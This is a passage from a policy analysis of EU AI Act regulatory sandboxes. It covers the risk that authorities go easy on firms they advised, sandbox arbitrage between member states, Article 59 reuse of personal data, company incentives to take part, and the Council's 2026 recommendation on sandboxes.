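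| EUSAiR pilots, October 2025 to June 2026 | An EU-funded project | Companies of any size and sector, with rolling applications | Room for up to 90 cases |

The Spanish and German schemes together handled 14 cases, and Spain turned away nearly three applicants for every one it accepted. The EUSAiR project planned for far more cases, but it could not offer guidance from the authority that will later supervise the product. National authorities will have to provide that guidance, and most have not yet handled a case.

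## Do sandboxes weaken or strengthen oversight?

### Advising a company and inspecting it later

Few authorities have handled a sandbox case, so the dispute over whether sandboxes weaken oversight is mostly about the incentives the AI Act gives authorities. Critics point out that an authority advises a company for months and may later inspect the same company's product. Article 57(11) requires it to use its discretion to support innovation, and it writes the exit report on work that it guided. If the product later discriminates, the authority has to admit that it gave poor advice or missed the problem, so it has a motive to find the product acceptable.

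The Regulatory Review reports a broader version of this objection from critics who think sandboxes make companies look officially approved without addressing systemic risk. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that researchers raised the same concern about financial sandboxes, calling it "risk-washing".

Defenders reply that the authority keeps all its corrective powers, including the power to stop a test and to act against the product after launch. The company also remains liable to anyone it harms, so it has its own reasons to look for faults. Ahern, a law professor in Dublin, reads the instruction to support innovation as applying only where a law already leaves room for judgment, for example by letting officials ask less of a small company than of a large one.

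This reply shows what a determined authority could do, but the critics doubt that authorities will be that determined. Liability is also a weak substitute for inspection in areas like recruitment, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her low.

Luxembourg's planned sandbox could blur the line between advice and approval. Ahern quotes a description of it as offering "an assurance of compliance" but no certification, which would be left to notified bodies. Ahern considers this a pragmatic workaround, since the Act grants no presumption of conformity. The assurance may be harmless for a medical device that a notified body assesses. But the provider of a CV-screening system assesses its own product, so its customers might mistake the assurance for approval.

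One possible remedy is to separate the advisers from the inspectors, so that inspectors can examine a product without having to defend their own advice. *How can AI regulatory sandboxes realise their potential under the AI Act?*, a policy brief from the German nonprofit appliedAI Institute for Europe, recommends the same separation for nearly the opposite reason. The institute argues that market surveillance authorities are too risk-averse for open experiments, so a specialised unit should run the sandbox and make its own decisions.

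Separating advisers from inspectors would also make the sandbox less useful to companies. The CV-screening start-up wanted an answer from the officials who might later inspect it. An adviser's answer is less useful if inspectors are free to disagree with it, but if they aren't, the separation has little practical effect. Spain's AI bill would instead put the supervisors in charge of the sandbox.

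The worry about leniency is reasonable, but nobody can test it yet. Until the high-risk requirements apply, no authority has to decide whether to enforce them against a former sandbox participant.

### Choosing the most lenient country

Article 58(2)(g) requires the common rules to ensure that participation in one country's sandbox "is mutually and uniformly recognised" and has the same legal effects throughout the EU. Critics fear that this will reward companies for picking the easiest authority. Marcelin expects some authorities to have more resources than others and warns that companies may choose a less stringent sandbox. Ahern calls this "sandbox arbitrage" and adds that an authority might attract companies because it knows much less than they do about the technology, or because it wants to look friendly to industry.

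Suppose one country's authority accepts bias tests on invented CVs and another's requires real ones. A start-up could apply to the first, get a favourable exit report and sell its system in both countries. If many companies did the same, the weaker test could become the norm.

Ahern proposes stronger coordination through the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The implementing regulation and the Board's templates now provide part of this, but two authorities can fill in the same template and still give different advice about invented CVs. Harmonised standards would narrow the range of advice, but most are late, and Ahern points out that early sandbox advice could later conflict with them. The Czech Republic may reduce this risk because it has made its national standards agency responsible for creating its sandbox.

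Article 58 also protects oversight by other countries. They must recognise that the start-up took part in the sandbox, which probably also means that they cannot fine it for conduct that the first authority's plan allowed. But they do not have to agree that the product complies, and their authorities can still test the system and order changes.

Ahern compares the problem with the uneven enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases, so a lenient authority can delay action in other countries too. The comparison is imperfect because the AI Act generally lets market surveillance authorities act against products on their own national markets.

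There is no evidence yet of companies shopping around between sandboxes. Until June 2026 only the Spanish sandbox was available, and it selected systems from Spanish companies. Even with more sandboxes to choose from, companies will not necessarily prefer a lenient one. Ahern accepts that some competition between authorities may be healthy, and expects companies to value efficiency, expertise and a single point of contact. An authority that answers hard questions well could attract applicants from abroad without lowering its standards.

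### Reusing personal data

Article 59 allows sandbox participants to develop, train and test certain AI systems on personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. It is the only provision in the Act that eases restrictions data protection law would otherwise place on activities in a sandbox.

The conditions are strict, and the participant must meet all of them:

- The system must serve a substantial public interest in public safety or health, the environment, sustainable energy, transport and critical infrastructure, or public administration and services.
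- The participant must need the data to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must be inadequate.
- The participant must watch for high risks to the people concerned and be able to stop the processing.
- The data must stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter. Personal data created in the sandbox may not leave it.
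- The processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned or limit their data protection rights.
- The participant must delete the data when it leaves the sandbox or the retention period ends. It must also log the processing and document how it trained and tested the system.
- The authority must publish a short summary of the project, except for sensitive operational data from police, border and asylum authorities.

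Police projects also need a basis in a specific EU or national law. A company developing software to detect sepsis early could train it on old hospital records if synthetic records were inadequate. It could not use the results to change the treatment of the patients in those records.

In Joint Opinion 5/2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the EDPS objected to the version of this provision in the Commission's proposal. They pointed out that data protection law already had rules on using data for a new purpose. They also criticised the proposal for not specifying how to weigh the interests of the people concerned or whether the resulting systems would be used only inside the sandbox. The final article protects those people in more detail, but it only partly settles whether the systems can be used outside the sandbox.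 The company must delete the hospital records, but Article 59 does not require it to discard the model it trained on them.

In its comments of March 2026, the EDPS was more concerned about projects that Article 59 does not cover, because a company might assume that a place in a sandbox gives it permission to use personal data. The EDPS asked the Commission to state in the implementing regulation that every project still needs a valid legal basis, and to require sandbox plans to specify the categories of personal data and the safeguards. It also found a gap in the Act. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents about high-risk systems, but the Act does not explicitly require a sandbox authority to consult them when it considers suspending a test because of a risk to those rights.

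In Joint Opinion 1/2026 on the Digital Omnibus, adopted on 20 January, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed the EU-level sandbox but warned that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights. According to AZOP's *EDPB*, a summary by the Croatian data protection authority, they wanted data protection authorities to be directly involved in that sandbox. The 2024 Act had required national authorities to involve them, but that duty did not cover the AI Office, which is not a national authority.

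The final regulation matches the opinion most closely on tests for bias. The two bodies wanted to limit the use of sensitive data in such tests to clearly defined situations where the risk of harm is sufficiently serious. The regulation partly meets their position by requiring that the use be strictly necessary.

### What authorities and companies could learn

Sandboxes may strengthen oversight by letting officials examine a product before its release and ask for changes while they are still cheap. Inspectors normally see a product only after its release, when the design is fixed and people may already have suffered harm. Officials also learn how the technology works, which should make them better inspectors, and the authority can share what it learns with lawmakers in its annual report. CIPL, a data policy think tank with corporate members, calls this "collaborative compliance" and argues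 that a well-designed sandbox can support innovation while maintaining strong protection of fundamental rights (CIPL, 2025).

The appliedAI Institute for Europe considers learning the most important purpose of sandboxes. It thinks officials misunderstand sandboxes if they treat them mainly as a way to speed up compliance, and it would reserve places for novel, socially useful systems that raise legal questions many companies share. One start-up it interviewed, Avisé Labs, was developing an early-warning system for patient care. The company could not find out how its system would perform without real clinical settings and data. It also faced unclear or conflicting demands from medical device law and the AI Act. If an authority clarified those demands once, other medical companies could use the answer.

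A single case can be enough to clarify a rule, and the Spanish guides are some evidence that a small group can produce something useful to outsiders, so having few cases is less of a problem than it first appears. It matters more for the claim that authorities will see dangerous systems before release. Participation is voluntary, so officials see products from companies willing to show them, and those are probably not the companies that most need watching.

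The choice of cases also affects what authorities learn. The EDPS suggests sandboxes for particular technologies as well as particular sectors. An authority that looks only at medical chatbots might notice false answers but miss a cause common to language models in general. The appliedAI Institute for Europe prefers real-world tests because theory and simulation may leave the hardest practical questions unanswered.

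Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because a company can keep its exit report secret. Spain's rules promised participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets and the information they supplied. The appliedAI Institute for Europe proposes admitting only companies that agree to the publication of key findings, and splitting each report into public and confidential parts. This seems a sensible compromise, because competitors do not need the start-up's source code to benefit from knowing whether the authority accepted invented CVs. Some companies might still stay away for fear that even a short summary would reveal too much.

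Sandboxes could also take staff away from enforcement. Ahern notes that financial sandboxes needed a lot of hands-on supervision while helping only a few firms, and that AI cases will require combined technical, legal and ethical expertise. If an authority has fifteen AI specialists and assigns five of them to a dozen sandbox projects, it has ten left for every other AI system on its market. The five should return as better inspectors, but if the authority hires nobody to replace them in the meantime, oversight could weaken before it improves. The Act requires sufficient resources for the sandbox but does not stop a government from taking them from the enforcement budget.

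### Why companies may stay away

Both sides assume that companies will want to take part. Ahern doubts this because companies must give up a lot for a limited reward. A company must apply, negotiate a plan, assign staff and show officials its trade secrets. It may also expose problems it could have fixed in private. In return, it gets advice and an exit report, but no general exemption from the rules.

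Companies can also get help more easily outside a sandbox. Member states must offer small companies guidance and answer their questions about the Act, and the AI Office's service desk also answers questions. Private firms sell test environments that involve no regulator. Once harmonised standards are available, a company can follow them and gain the presumption of conformity that a sandbox cannot give. Ahern cites anecdotal evidence from advisers that large companies may skip the sandbox and rely on their own lawyers and testing teams. Small companies need the help more, but critics cited by The Regulatory Review question whether these companies have the legal expertise to get through the application and the supervision that follows.

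Spain received 44 applications for twelve sandbox places, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. The evidence is not conclusive, because Spain offered training and close support when there was little other practical guidance on the Act. Demand may fall as standards and free advice become available, or rise as the high-risk deadlines approach.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe proposes attracting companies by offering data, computing power, fixed response times and preferential access to public funding and contracts. Some researchers cited by Ahern would also give successful participants a presumption of conformity. This would make joining much more worthwhile, but it would also make a lenient exit report more dangerous, because inspectors would have to show that the product broke the rules before they could act. Offering computing power and quick answers doesn't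 create this risk. Ahern also suggests requiring participants to insure against harm to third parties. This would add to their costs, but it would limit their exposure to claims and make injured people more likely to be compensated.

### The Council's recommendation on sandboxes in general

On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes of all kinds, alongside a law to help innovative companies grow. The member states agreed on the recommendation in early December. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the Council's statement of 4 December allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements inside a sandbox.

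Article 57 requires every member state to provide a sandbox, while the proposed Council recommendation only invites states to follow common principles. The recommendation is also meant as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser*.

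Suppose a city wants to test delivery robots, but national traffic law bans them from pavements. The recommendation encourages the state to set up a sandbox in which an authority could lift the ban for a few months. The authority would still need a legal basis, usually an experimentation clause. The robot's AI would remain subject to the AI Act, because a non-binding recommendation cannot override an EU regulation.

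The text also asks states to set clear conditions for taking part, which could cover liability, confidential information and a plan for reaching the market. It calls for procedures to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm. Authorities involved in cross-border tests should agree on who is responsible for what. The Council also encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes, which could help fill the gap left by studies of financial sandboxes that measured funding but not harm.

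Supporters see the recommendation as more than administrative coordination. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared European culture of innovation. It also fits the appliedAI Institute for Europe's earlier call for governments to look for gaps in existing experimentation clauses and write new clauses where needed.

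The critics' worries about AI sandboxes apply more strongly to schemes that grant exemptions. Under Article 57, participants who act in good faith avoid fines, but the rules still apply. A sandbox that lifts the pavement ban temporarily removes the rule, so pedestrians depend on the conditions the authority sets. The Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government note in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026). Because the recommendation is voluntary, a state could adopt the exemptions without following the advice on evaluating them.
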